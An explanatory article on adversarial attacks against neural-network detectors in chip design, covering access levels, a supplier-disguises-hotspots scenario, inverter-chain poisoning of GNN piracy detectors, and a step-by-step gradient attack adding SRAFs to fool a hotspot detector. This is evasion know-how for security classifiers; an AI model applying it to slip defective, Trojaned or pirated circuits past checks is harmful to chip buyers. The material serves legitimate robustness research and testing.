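# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on neural-network classifiers in electronic design automation

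## Neural-network detectors in chip design and why someone would fool them

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design integrated circuits, check them and prepare them for manufacture. Several of these checks now use neural networks, for example to predict whether a layout is likely to print with a defect or to detect malicious logic hidden in a circuit. These networks are open to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input so that the network misclassifies it. Researchers already knew of such attacks from image recognition when Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) brought them to chip design in *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, which describes an attack on networks that screen layouts for printing defects.

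A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can calculate which change to a design will change the output most. A black-box attacker can only submit designs and read the network's output. How the two attacks compare depends partly on facts about chips that have no counterpart in photographs, especially which changes a design tolerates and how to tell whether a changed design is still defective.

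### From netlist to printed chip

A netlist describes a circuit as logic gates and the wires that connect them. Placement software gives each gate a position on the chip. Routing software then draws the wires as metal lines on several stacked layers, joined by small vertical connections called vias. The result is a layout, a drawing made of polygons. Mask preparation turns each layer into a mask, a plate whose pattern a lithography machine projects onto the silicon wafer with light. Manufacturing can take hundreds of steps. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making optical chips, counts lithography among the most critical because it largely determines how fine a pattern the process can resolve.

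The shapes on a modern chip are much smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them. The light diffracts and neighbouring shapes affect one another, so the printed outline differs from the drawn one. Some patterns fail when the process drifts slightly, and two wires merge or one breaks. A layout pattern that is likely to print defectively is called a hotspot. Design rules, such as minimum widths and spacings, catch the obvious cases, but a layout can pass every rule and still contain hotspots. Siemens sells its Calibre LFD tool for finding manufacturing failures in layouts that already pass the rules.

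Engineers have two standard remedies. Optical proximity correction (OPC) reshapes the polygons on the mask to compensate for the expected distortion. Sub-resolution assist features (SRAFs) are extra shapes on the mask, too small to print, that change the light falling on neighbouring shapes. Liu and colleagues show a layout with two vias that print only in small part. After SRAFs are inserted, the printed vias come close to the intended ones. Because SRAFs can fix hotspots, they complicate any attack that uses them to disguise hotspots.

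Engineers use simulation to find out whether a pattern will print. An optical model, commonly the Hopkins diffraction model, approximates how the mask's image falls on the wafer, and a model of the light-sensitive resist turns that image into printed contours. Liu and colleagues grade the contours by edge placement error. Each via has four measuring points, one at the centre of each edge, and the error is the perpendicular distance from that point to the printed contour. If any error in a clip (a cut-out of the layout, here 2,000 nm on a side) exceeds 2 nm, the clip is a hotspot. The label is binary but the error is continuous, so two clips with worst errors of 1.9 nm and 2.1 nm get different labels even though they print almost identically.

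### Why a network does the screening

Simulation is accurate but slow. *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "golden" solution in mainstream tools, but ElManhawy and Kwan of Mentor, a Siemens business, report in *Fast LFD flows with pattern matching and machine learning* that most design companies no longer find it practical to simulate an entire chip. The older shortcut, pattern matching, compares a new layout with a library of known hotspots. It is fast but tends to miss patterns that are not in the library. A neural network trained on thousands of clips labelled by simulation is supposed to learn how shapes relate to printability, and so recognise hotspots that were not in its training data.

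In the flow that ElManhawy and Kwan describe, the network sorts sampled locations into potential hotspots and non-hotspots, and only the potential hotspots are simulated. After training on three 7 nm designs, their network found nearly all the critical hotspots that full simulation found on a fourth. *Litho hotspot analysis gets machine-learning turbocharge* (Dempsey, 2020) reports a similar project by Samsung Foundry and Mentor. Their network cut the area that needed full simulation to between 1% and 5% and identified 90% of the potential problems on two test chips, so it missed about a tenth even though no one was trying to fool it.

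An attack has more serious consequences when the simulator runs only on regions that the network flags, because a hotspot that the network classifies as clean is never simulated.

Vendors' documents confirm that commercial products use such networks. According to Siemens' product fact sheet *Calibre LFD and Calibre ML-LFD*, the machine-learning version uses a deep neural network to locate and predict hotspots without the computationally heavy OPC models. Siemens' *Calibre IC Manufacturing in 2025* (2026) describes machine learning as pervasive in the company's manufacturing tools. It also mentions a flow that predicts defects from layout features, which Siemens presented with AMD at a 2025 TSMC event. GlobalFoundries and Cadence (2021) announced a layout-analysis tool with built-in machine-learning models, which GlobalFoundries had qualified for two of its processes.

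Rey (2026), in the Siemens white paper *How AI is transforming IC signoff and manufacturing*, lists hotspot prediction and defect classification among the uses of trained models, but credits the accuracy of signoff, the final approval of a design before manufacture, to deterministic engines. The networks speed up work around those engines but have not replaced them. The ML-LFD fact sheet describes a regression algorithm, which predicts a quantity, whereas Liu and colleagues attacked two-class networks that they had trained themselves. Their results are therefore evidence about a type of detector and only indirectly about a product. Screening with networks could also become less useful, since Siemens is moving lithography computations onto graphics processors. If simulation became fast enough to run everywhere, an attacker would gain very little by fooling the network.

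### Detectors that read netlists

Other detectors work at an earlier stage, on the circuit itself. A netlist is naturally a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges, and a graph neural network (GNN) takes such a graph as input. Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2022), in *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security*, survey its uses. The network starts with a list of features for each node $v$, which for a circuit might include the gate's type, and treats that list as a first vector $z_v^{(0)}$. It then updates all the vectors in rounds:

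$$a_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{z_u^{(l-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad z_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(z_v^{(l-1)}, a_v^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. AGG pools their vectors, for instance by summing or averaging them, and UPDATE combines the result with the node's own vector. After $L$ rounds, each vector contains information about the part of the circuit within $L$ connections of its gate. The network classifies the whole circuit by merging the node vectors into one and classifying that vector.

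The two tasks in the survey that matter most here are finding hardware Trojans and recognising piracy, where one company's circuit appears in another's product. Hardware Trojans are malicious additions that lie dormant until a rare combination of signals triggers them, then leak a key or corrupt the output. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a later survey, reports that security assessment in EDA tools increasingly relies on machine learning for both tasks.

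A GNN detector is vulnerable because it judges a circuit by its structure, meaning which gates connect to which, while piracy and sabotage depend largely on what the circuit does, and a great many different structures can perform the same function.

### Classifiers, thresholds and adversarial examples

All these detectors are classifiers, or become classifiers once someone sets a threshold. A classifier is a function $F$ that takes a design, encoded as numbers $x$, and returns one probability per class:

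$$F(x) = (z_1, \dots, z_m), \qquad 0 \le z_i \le 1, \qquad z_1 + \dots + z_m = 1$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A hotspot detector has only two classes, so a single number $p(x)$, the probability of "hotspot", describes its whole output. The detector flags a clip when $p(x)$ reaches a decision threshold $\tau$. Liu and colleagues use $\tau = 0.5$, which is equivalent to picking the more likely class.

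The threshold $\tau$ can also be set below 0.5. *MAGNet* (2025) describes a network that predicts where a layout will break design rules. It gives each point of a 256 × 256 map a probability and flags every point at 0.1 or above, because a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. A lower threshold also makes the detector harder to fool, since an attacker has to push a flawed clip's probability below 0.1 instead of just below 0.5. However, it causes more false alarms on honest designs.

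An adversarial example is an input $x'$ made from a correctly classified input $x$. It is close to $x$ by some measure of distance and has the same true class, but the classifier gives it a different one. In the usual demonstration, adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a horse makes the network label it an airplane. Anyone can see that the picture still shows a horse, but the true class of an altered chip layout has to be verified because people can't reliably judge it by eye.

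### The supplier with a flawed block

Chip companies buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside suppliers. In a scenario described by Liu and colleagues, a designer is considering a hard macro, a block that comes as a finished layout, supposedly with its SRAFs already in place. To check its quality quickly, the designer runs the layout through a hotspot detector, perhaps a commercial tool on a local machine or in the cloud. The supplier knows that the block has hotspots but, to avoid the work of fixing them, adds a few SRAFs chosen to make the detector report the bad regions as clean. The motive may be money or sabotage, since a buyer who discovers the defects late will lose time repairing them. If nobody discovers them, fewer of the manufactured chips will work.

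The harm this does depends on what checks follow the detector. A buyer who runs a full simulation before manufacture will find the hotspots, so the attack only causes a delay, but one who simulates only the flagged regions may not find them until the chip has been made. The scenario also requires the supplier's SRAFs to remain in the layout until the mask is made. Rey describes OPC and related mask work as part of manufacturing, after the designer has handed over the design. A foundry that generated its own SRAFs at that point would discard the supplier's, which would remove the disguise. The threat is therefore most credible as an attack on a purchasing decision, where a quick screening result may be the buyer's only evidence.

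Netlists can also come from dishonest suppliers. Alrahis and colleagues point out that someone at an outside provider can add Trojan logic to a block before selling it, and that person would want the buyer's Trojan detector to miss it. Similarly, someone who pirates a circuit would want to rearrange its gates until a neural network no longer finds the copy similar to the original.

### The same edits as a test

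The attack is worth studying even when no one intends harm. An engineer who keeps adjusting a layout until the detector returns "non-hotspot" is unintentionally running much the same search, and may end up with a layout that passes the detector but still prints badly. Researchers can run the search deliberately to learn what a detector responds to. For netlists, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* treats adversarial circuits as red-teaming that exposes a detector's blind spots.

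Even without an attack, there was reason to doubt that neural-network hotspot detectors had learned anything like the physics of printing. In *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection*, Reddy, Madkour and Makris examined detectors that found about 98% of the hotspots in the field's standard benchmark, a dataset from a 2012 contest. They showed that the benchmark's test hotspots closely resembled its training hotspots, and that a simple, older type of classifier did about as well as the deep networks. They then built a new test set containing 164 hotspots unlike anything in the training data. One deep-learning detector found 14% of these and another found 1%.

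Sun and colleagues mapped the parts of an input that most influenced a network's decision. For several leading hotspot detectors, these parts were well away from the place where simulation located the defect, so the networks were often right for reasons unconnected to the fault. Sun and colleagues trained their own network to reproduce the simulated defect locations before training it to classify. It found 99.78% of hotspots with a false alarm rate of 5.29%, so training a network to focus on the real defect need not reduce its accuracy.

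Adversarial edits test the same weakness. Reddy and colleagues used patterns far from the training data, whereas an attacker starts with a hotspot that the detector classifies correctly and looks for a small change that makes the detector misclassify it. Liu and colleagues found cases in which adding one or two SRAFs was enough. They consider this worrying because, intuitively, such a small change should not do much to fix a hotspot.

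### Legal edits

Standard attacks on photographs, which shift the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to notice, do not work on chip layouts. In the images that Liu and colleagues feed to their detectors, each pixel represents one square nanometre and has the value 1 if a shape covers it and 0 if none does. A value of 0.03 corresponds to nothing that a mask could contain. Flipping single pixels from 0 to 1 does not work either, because it would scatter specks one nanometre wide over a layer whose narrowest permitted shape is 40 nm across.

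The attacker has to make legal edits, changes that keep the circuit's function and break no design rule. Moving a via could alter the function, so Liu and colleagues leave the vias alone and only add SRAFs, under these rules:

- New shapes go on the SRAF layer and nowhere else.
- Each one is a rectangle 40 nm wide and between 40 and 90 nm long, placed horizontally or vertically.
- Any two SRAFs lie at least 40 nm apart.
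- No added SRAF overlaps the forbidden zone around a via, a square whose edges lie 100 nm outside the via's own.

The vias measure 70 nm on a side, so each one blocks a square 270 nm across. The experiments further limited the rectangles to six lengths in steps of 10 nm, all horizontal. Even the largest permitted rectangle covers only 3,600 of the clip's four million square nanometres, less than 0.1%.

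Under these rules, an attack on a layout must choose whole shapes from a finite list of sizes and positions, while an attack on a photograph can make tiny adjustments over a continuous range. The changes to a layout are also visible, but the added SRAFs don't look suspicious because layouts already contain many SRAFs. Liu and colleagues compare them to a sticker on a traffic sign that a driver sees and ignores but that makes an image classifier misread the sign.

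For netlists, the corresponding rule is functional equivalence, meaning that the edited circuit must give the same outputs as the original for every input. For example, an attacker can replace an AND gate with a NAND gate followed by an inverter. This replaces one node in the graph with two of different types but leaves the logic unchanged. *NetDeTox* (2025), which presents an attack of this kind, notes that earlier ones considerably increased the circuit's area and worsened its timing. A buyer might notice these effects even if the edits fooled the detector.

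### Is the defect still there?

If an attacker adds three legal SRAFs and the detector's output changes from "hotspot" to "non-hotspot", the detector may now be wrong. But the SRAFs may also have repaired the layout, as they are designed to do, in which case the new output is correct. The detector's output is the same in both cases. Clips near the 2 nm limit are especially ambiguous because a slight change in the light can move them across it.

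Only simulation can show whether an altered layout has fooled the detector or actually lost its defect. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated their altered layouts with the settings that had produced the original labels, and found that most but not all were still hotspots. The number of defects rose in some layouts, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest. Two figures therefore need separate names. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified designs that the attack causes the detector to misclassify, and studies usually calculate it from the detector's output alone. The verified success rate is the share of attacked designs that fool the detector and still have the defect in simulation. A supplier who wants to pass off bad work, or a researcher who wants to show that a network has not learned the physics, needs the verified figure.

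Verification also limits which data a study can use. The 2012 contest dataset comes without design rules or simulation settings, so outsiders cannot confirm that an edited clip is legal or still contains a hotspot. For this reason, Liu and colleagues generated their own 10,403 clips. They also tried the attack on the contest data, using design rules they had inferred, and argued that such small changes were unlikely to have removed the hotspots. That is probably right for most of the clips, but their own simulations had shown that small changes sometimes do remove a hotspot, so the result on the contest data is weaker evidence.

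Attacks on netlists are easier to verify, because a legal edit must preserve the circuit's function. If a rewritten circuit is functionally equivalent to the stolen design, a detector that clears it has missed a copy. Trojans need a further check, since a rewrite that disabled the trigger would leave a harmless circuit that a detector would be right to pass. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* describes TrojanGYM, a system that generates Trojans to test detectors and includes a functional check on the designs it counts as evasions.

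## What the attacker can see: weights, scores, labels or nothing

A black-box attacker learns more from each submission when the detector returns a score rather than only a label. Suppose a supplier submits a flawed clip and the detector returns "hotspot" with a probability of 0.83. The supplier adds one SRAF, resubmits the clip and gets "hotspot" with a probability of 0.71. The clip still fails, but the supplier now knows that the SRAF helped and can keep it while trying further changes. If the detector had returned only "hotspot" both times, the supplier could not tell whether the SRAF had helped, hurt or done nothing.

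| What the attacker has | What one interaction reveals | Attacks this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The output for a design, and its gradient: how a small change at each point of the input would alter that output | Gradient attacks, plus every attack that needs only scores or labels |
| Architecture or training data, but no weights | Nothing about the detector's answer to a particular design, unless the attacker can also query it | Training a surrogate model that resembles the target, computing gradients on it and relying on transfer |
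| Confidence scores | Whether an edit moved the detector towards the wrong answer, and how far | Score-based search, or training a surrogate on the scores |
| Labels only | Which side of the threshold the design is on | Label-only search near the threshold, or training a surrogate on the labels |
| No access to the target | Nothing | Transfer from a surrogate trained on other data, or guesswork |

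For a clip of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, one gradient calculation produces four million numbers, one per pixel. A score query to a two-class detector returns one number, and a label query returns a yes or a no.

An attacker may know the architecture or training data, be able to query the classifier, or both. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of defences for image classifiers, distinguishes a "mixed" attacker, who has training data and can also query for labels, from a "pure" black-box attacker, who has only the data.

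Definitions of white-box access also vary. Liu and colleagues give their white-box attacker the architecture, weights and biases. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) and *Attacking a CNN-based Layout Hotspot Detector Using Group Gradient Method*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, add the training data. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of network for images.) The difference rarely matters for a gradient attack, which needs only the architecture and weights.

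### Poisoning needs a different kind of access

All the attackers in the table change only the designs they submit to a finished network. A poisoning attacker changes the network itself by tampering with its training data. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) considers a chip company that pays an outside firm to train its GNN. The firm adds a chain of inversions to some of the training circuits, using an even number so that they cancel out, and gives those circuits the label it wants the network to return. The network learns to associate the chain with that label, and an accomplice can later add the same chain to a stolen circuit to get it passed. One experiment targeted GNN4IP, a GNN that compares two circuits to detect piracy. When the chain was a fifth of the circuit's size and the firm had poisoned 20% of the training examples, every pirated test circuit with the chain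 passed. Accuracy on ordinary circuits stayed at 100%, so the company's acceptance test would not have revealed the tampering. *GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2026) describes a later version whose attacker cannot see inside the network and uses a surrogate to decide where to put the added logic. That attacker still has to alter training circuits, which the supplier of a single block usually cannot do.

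### What researchers mean by "black-box"

The black-box attacker in Liu and colleagues' study sees both the predicted class and its probability, so the attack is score-based. The detectors take numerical features as input instead of the layout image, and the attacker computes and submits these features. Software cuts each clip into 400 blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard tool of image compression, to summarise each block with 32 or 36 numbers that measure its coarsest patterns of light and dark.

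A user of a commercial tool might not know which features it computes, but the attack would probably still work, because the search only compares the probabilities the tool returns. If the tool accepted layout files and ran the same transform internally, the search would get the same probabilities. Knowing the features would matter more to someone training a surrogate model.

Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024), in *AttackGNN*, attack netlist classifiers with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their attacker may read scores or labels, but has no access to the network's parameters or training labels. For GNN4IP, the reward uses only the verdict:

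$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if GNN4IP returns "not pirated"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The learning program therefore works from labels in this case. It is still not a strict label-only test, because the threat model permits scores and the researchers used GNN4IP's similarity scores to compare two sets of possible edits. They also described each circuit to the program by features such as its number of gates of each type, partly because these are close to the features that GNN4IP uses. An attacker who knew nothing about GNN4IP's design would not have had that hint.

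A label query can also return far more than one yes or no. TrojanSAINT, another of their targets, labels every gate in a circuit as Trojan or clean, so a query about a circuit with several thousand gates returns several thousand labels. Gohil and colleagues combine these into a reward:

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR})$$

TPR is the share of Trojan gates the detector finds, and TNR is the share of clean gates it labels as clean. An attacker who inserted the Trojan knows which gates belong to it and can calculate both rates. The reward rises gradually as the detector makes more mistakes, so it guides a search much as a confidence score would.

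The attacker in *NetDeTox* explicitly receives real-valued scores and knows nothing about the architecture, parameters or training data. GNN4IP again serves as a target, but here the attacker reads the similarity it calculates between two circuits. If the network represents the circuits by vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_2) = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{|z_1|\,|z_2|}$$

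which ranges from −1 to 1. Alrahis and colleagues, by contrast, describe GNN4IP as comparing this number with a threshold and returning only a binary verdict. The same network can therefore be a score-based target or a label-only one, depending on what its interface displays. The distinction matters for *NetDeTox*, whose program earns a reward for each reduction in the score, minus a penalty for added circuit area. With verdicts alone, it would get no sign of progress until the verdict changed.

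*TrojanGYM* (2026) also feeds the detector's output back into the search, using it to decide which Trojans to keep and how to revise them. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* describes that feedback as a continuous score. Yang and colleagues define a black-box attacker as someone who can query the detector and access "the prediction", which could mean a probability or a class. None of these threat models describes a strict label-only test, in which the attacker gets one verdict per design and no other information about the detector.

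### More access cannot lower the best possible success rate

An attacker who holds the weights can run any attack that uses only queries, because they can calculate the detector's output for any design themselves. Similarly, someone who reads scores and knows the threshold can work out the labels. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{label}}$, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{score}}$ and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{white}}$ be the sets of attack algorithms available with labels, scores and full weights, and let $r(A)$ be the success rate of algorithm $A$. Then

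$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{label}} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{score}} \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{white}}$$

and therefore

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{label}}} r(A) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{score}}} r(A) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{white}}} r(A)$$

Under the inclusion principle, an attacker's best possible success rate cannot fall as access grows, because the attacker can ignore any extra information. This assumes that the attackers being compared work on the same designs, may make the same edits and can evaluate the same number of candidates. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise describes the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one.

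A particular white-box algorithm can still do worse than a black-box one in experiments. On the deeper of Liu and colleagues' two networks, the black-box attack fooled the detector on 93.3% of clips and the white-box attack on 85.5%. The white-box algorithm used gradients to shortlist 180 possible SRAFs at each step, about 11% of the available choices, and tried only those, while the black-box algorithm tried every choice. Liu and colleagues point out that the two algorithms become equivalent if the shortlist includes every choice. Someone with the weights could therefore have matched the black-box result by using more computing time. A different search might do better than 93.3%, because the black-box algorithm adds the best single SRAF at each step and never goes back to test other combinations.

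A white-box algorithm can also fail because the gradients are misleading. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives an example with defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network's output respond very little to small changes in the input. A simple gradient attack on the defended network failed. The researchers then trained a surrogate to imitate the network and used the surrogate's gradients to create adversarial examples, which the defended network misclassified. An attacker with the weights could have trained the same surrogate, so the defence stopped one white-box algorithm without making the network secure against white-box attackers.

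For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning that a defence may be interfering with the gradients. *PDPGD* (2021) also notes that gradient-free attacks often do better against such defences. Liu and colleagues' original networks had no such defence, so the short list of candidates more likely explains their result.

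An attack that succeeds with little access is also available to an attacker with more. If a program can get a stolen circuit past GNN4IP using verdicts alone, someone with the weights can do the same. But a detector that withstands a label-only attack may still fail against one that uses gradients, and a successful gradient attack does not show that a label-only attacker would succeed. Yang and colleagues study only white-box attacks because, they argue, adversarial examples transfer between networks and so apply to black-box settings as well. This empirical claim has to be tested by submitting clips made for one detector to another.

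The principle also does not rank attackers who have different kinds of knowledge. An attacker who has the training data but cannot query the detector can train a surrogate on the original examples but cannot run a score-based search. The reverse is true of an attacker who has scores but no training data, and either could do better on a given detector.

### What a supplier could realistically see

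In the hard-macro scenario, the buyer runs the detector and the supplier may never have access to the buyer's copy. The supplier's best option is probably to license the same tool and query that copy before delivering the block. This works as long as both copies contain the same network. If the buyer uses another version, or has retrained the network on its own layouts, the supplier has to rely on the attack transferring to the buyer's network. A supplier without a licence might learn only whether the buyer accepts or rejects each block, and would be limited to a very slow label-only attack.

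When a tool runs on the user's own machine, the weights are there too, but normally not in a usable form, so most users have only black-box access. Under its academic licence, Siemens supplies software only as machine-readable object code and treats it as a trade secret. A vendor can also encrypt the file that contains the network. However, ordinary software has to decrypt the weights before using them, so a skilled attacker might be able to copy them from memory and gain white-box access.

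Whether a local user sees scores or only labels depends on the interface, and sometimes on its settings. If a tool reports only "hotspot" or "non-hotspot" but lets the user adjust the threshold $\tau$, for example to reduce false alarms, the user can submit the same clip at $\tau = 0.5$, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each submission halves the range in which the probability $p(x)$ can lie, so after ten submissions the user knows it to within about 0.001. An adjustable threshold would turn a label-only tool into a score-based one, though it would take about ten times as many queries.

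Cloud services give the vendor more control. The *Cloud Services Agreement* of Synopsys, a large EDA vendor, covers both software that customers run in their own cloud environment and software that Synopsys hosts for them. Both kinds may contact Synopsys' servers so that the company can monitor use, check compliance and collect usage data. For hosted products, Synopsys agrees to access customers' data only to provide its services. The agreement therefore does not show that anyone examines submitted designs, but thousands of runs on nearly identical clips could attract attention through their volume alone. They would also cost money for customers who pay by use.

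Synopsys also forbids customers to reverse-engineer its products, conduct penetration tests on them or disclose benchmark results to third parties. Such terms probably deter honest researchers more than they deter a supplier who is already prepared to sell a defective block. The *Academic Use Terms and Conditions Addendum for CMC* (2024) from Cadence, another large EDA vendor, prohibits academic users from benchmarking Cadence's tools against competing products. Cadence may also require them to remove or redact published material that tends to reveal its confidential information. These restrictions may help explain why the published attacks target research networks. Siemens has also added separate rules for AI services, the *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026), which supplement its main customer agreements.

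Research detectors are much more exposed. Gohil and colleagues downloaded the code for GNN4IP and TrojanSAINT from public repositories, and Yang and colleagues published the code for their attack on a hotspot detector. If a company deployed a public network unchanged, an attacker could download the weights and have white-box access. If the company retrained the network on private designs, the attacker would know the architecture but not the weights, and would have to train a surrogate or send queries.

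Insiders can have full access even to a closed commercial product. An employee of the vendor might copy the weights, and so might an outside firm hired to train the network, like the one in Alrahis and colleagues' scenario. The vendor's engineers can also use their access to test the network with gradient attacks before release. A customer testing the product independently can usually only query it, and may need the vendor's permission to publish the results.

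## Gradient attacks on lithographic hotspot detectors

An attacker who has a hotspot detector's weights can calculate its gradient by backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. In training, backpropagation finds how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and finds how the output would change if each pixel's value changed slightly.

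Let $J(x)$ be any number calculated from the network's output for an image $x$. If the attacker adds a small change $\eta_i$ to each pixel $x_i$, then

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i \eta_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ consists of the derivatives $\partial J/\partial x_i$, one per pixel. One forward and backward pass through the network computes all of them. The formula is a linear estimate, so it assumes that the effect of changing a pixel's value is proportional to the size of the change. This is nearly true for small changes but often false for large ones.

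### Gradient sign methods

The first gradient attacks on photographs needed a slow optimisation for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a much faster method from linear models, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ shifts the total most by moving every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For example, with 10,000 pixels, weights of about 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the total shifts by 1, although no single pixel has changed noticeably.

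Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J(x,y)$ is the training loss, which is large when the network gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a neural network's to 89.4% on a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$.

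An attacker who wants a specific wrong class can instead subtract the sign of the gradient of that class's loss from the input. For a hotspot detector, this targeted attack is identical to the untargeted one, because "non-hotspot" is the only alternative to "hotspot".

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones:

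$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x'_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_N, y)\big)\Big\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ was 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. The iterated attack improves on the single-step method because it recalculates the gradient at the current image $x'_N$ before each step, so it can change direction when the network's response changes. Liu and colleagues print the gradient at the original image $x$ in their summary of this method. Taken literally, that would repeat the same step and gain nothing over the single-step method. On 50,000 photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterated attack produced better adversarial images than the single step for values of $\epsilon$ below 48.

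Later versions also start from a random point near the original image. One of them, projected gradient descent, has become the standard attack for benchmarking defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

None of these methods can produce a legal layout, so the attacks on hotspot detectors use the gradient only to choose which whole SRAFs to add or remove.

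### Carrying the gradient back to the layout

The detectors that Liu and colleagues attacked present a further obstacle because their neural networks take only discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients as input, not the layout image. For each block of 100 × 100 pixels, the nine-layer Network A gets the 32 lowest-frequency coefficients and the fifteen-layer Network B gets 36. Network A therefore receives 12,800 coefficients that summarise four million pixels.

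Ordinary backpropagation through such a network stops at the coefficients. The attacker could adjust those and then reconstruct a layout from them, but Liu and colleagues give three reasons why this fails. An exact reconstruction requires the discarded coefficients, nothing makes the reconstructed shapes obey the design rules, and it is hard to find a change in the coefficients that moves pixels from exactly 0 to exactly 1.

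Their solution relies on the formula for a DCT coefficient. For a block with pixel values $I_{n_1,n_2}$, it is

$$D_{k_1,k_2} = \sum_{n_1=0}^{99}\sum_{n_2=0}^{99} I_{n_1,n_2}\, \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{100}\Big(n_1+\tfrac12\Big)k_1\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{100}\Big(n_2+\tfrac12\Big)k_2\right]$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the coefficient and set its frequency in each direction. The cosines don't depend on the layout, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels with fixed weights. A convolution layer, the basic component of a CNN, calculates exactly this kind of sum by sliding a grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Liu and colleagues built a convolution layer with one 100 × 100 filter per coefficient and moved each filter 100 pixels at a time, so that it covers each block once. They put this layer in front of the trained network.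 The combined network gives the same answers as before and needs no retraining, but it now takes the layout image as input.

Backpropagation can then continue to the pixels. If $L$ is the attacker's loss and $W_K(n_1,n_2)$ is the weight of filter $K$ at a given pixel, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{n_1,n_2}} = \sum_K \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_K}\, W_K(n_1,n_2)$$

where the sum runs over the coefficients kept for that block. Within a block, the gradient is therefore a mixture of a few dozen smooth waves, and neighbouring pixels have almost the same value.

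Giving Network A more detailed input seems to have made it easier to fool, although one retrained network is thin evidence for a general rule. The detectors receive only low frequencies and so miss fine detail. To test whether this makes them easy to fool, Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a variant of Network A on 160 coefficients per block in *Adversarial Perturbation Attacks on ML-based CAD*, the 2020 journal version of their study. The gradient attack fooled the variant on every clip and needed an average of 2.9 SRAFs, compared with 5.3 for the original.

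### The pixel-gradient attack

With the gradient available at every pixel, the attacker needs a loss to reduce. The network's output for a clip consists of two probabilities, $1-P$ for "non-hotspot" and $P$ for "hotspot", and the attacker would like them to be 1 and 0. Liu and colleagues use the squared distance between the actual and desired outputs:

$$L = (1-P-1)^2 + P^2 = 2P^2$$

Squaring makes little practical difference. The loss increases with $P$, and its gradient is the gradient of $P$ multiplied by $4P$, a factor that is the same for every pixel. The attack would rank the possible SRAFs in the same order if it used $P$ directly.

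Let $R_k$ be the set of pixels that a candidate SRAF would fill. All of them would change from 0 to 1, so the straight-line estimate of the SRAF's effect on the loss is the sum of the gradient over those pixels:

$$S_k = \sum_{(i,j)\in R_k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}, \qquad L(\text{clip with SRAF } k) \approx L(\text{clip}) + S_k$$

A strongly negative $S_k$ suggests that the SRAF would push the detector towards "non-hotspot". The attack then proceeds as follows:

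1. Run the combined network forwards and backwards on the clip to get the gradient at every pixel.
2. Slide rectangles of the six permitted lengths over the clip in steps of 40 nm, staying 200 nm from its edges. Discard every position that would break a spacing rule or enter a forbidden zone.
3. Add up the gradient inside each remaining rectangle.
4. Take the $n$ rectangles with the most negative sums. Insert each one by itself into a copy of the clip, and run the network to find the actual loss.
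5. Keep the SRAF that gave the lowest actual loss. Stop if the detector now classifies the clip as a non-hotspot, and otherwise start again from step 1 with the altered clip.

Liu and colleagues call $n$ the check parameter and set it to 180. They allow the attack to add at most 20 SRAFs per clip and count it as a failure if it has not succeeded by then.

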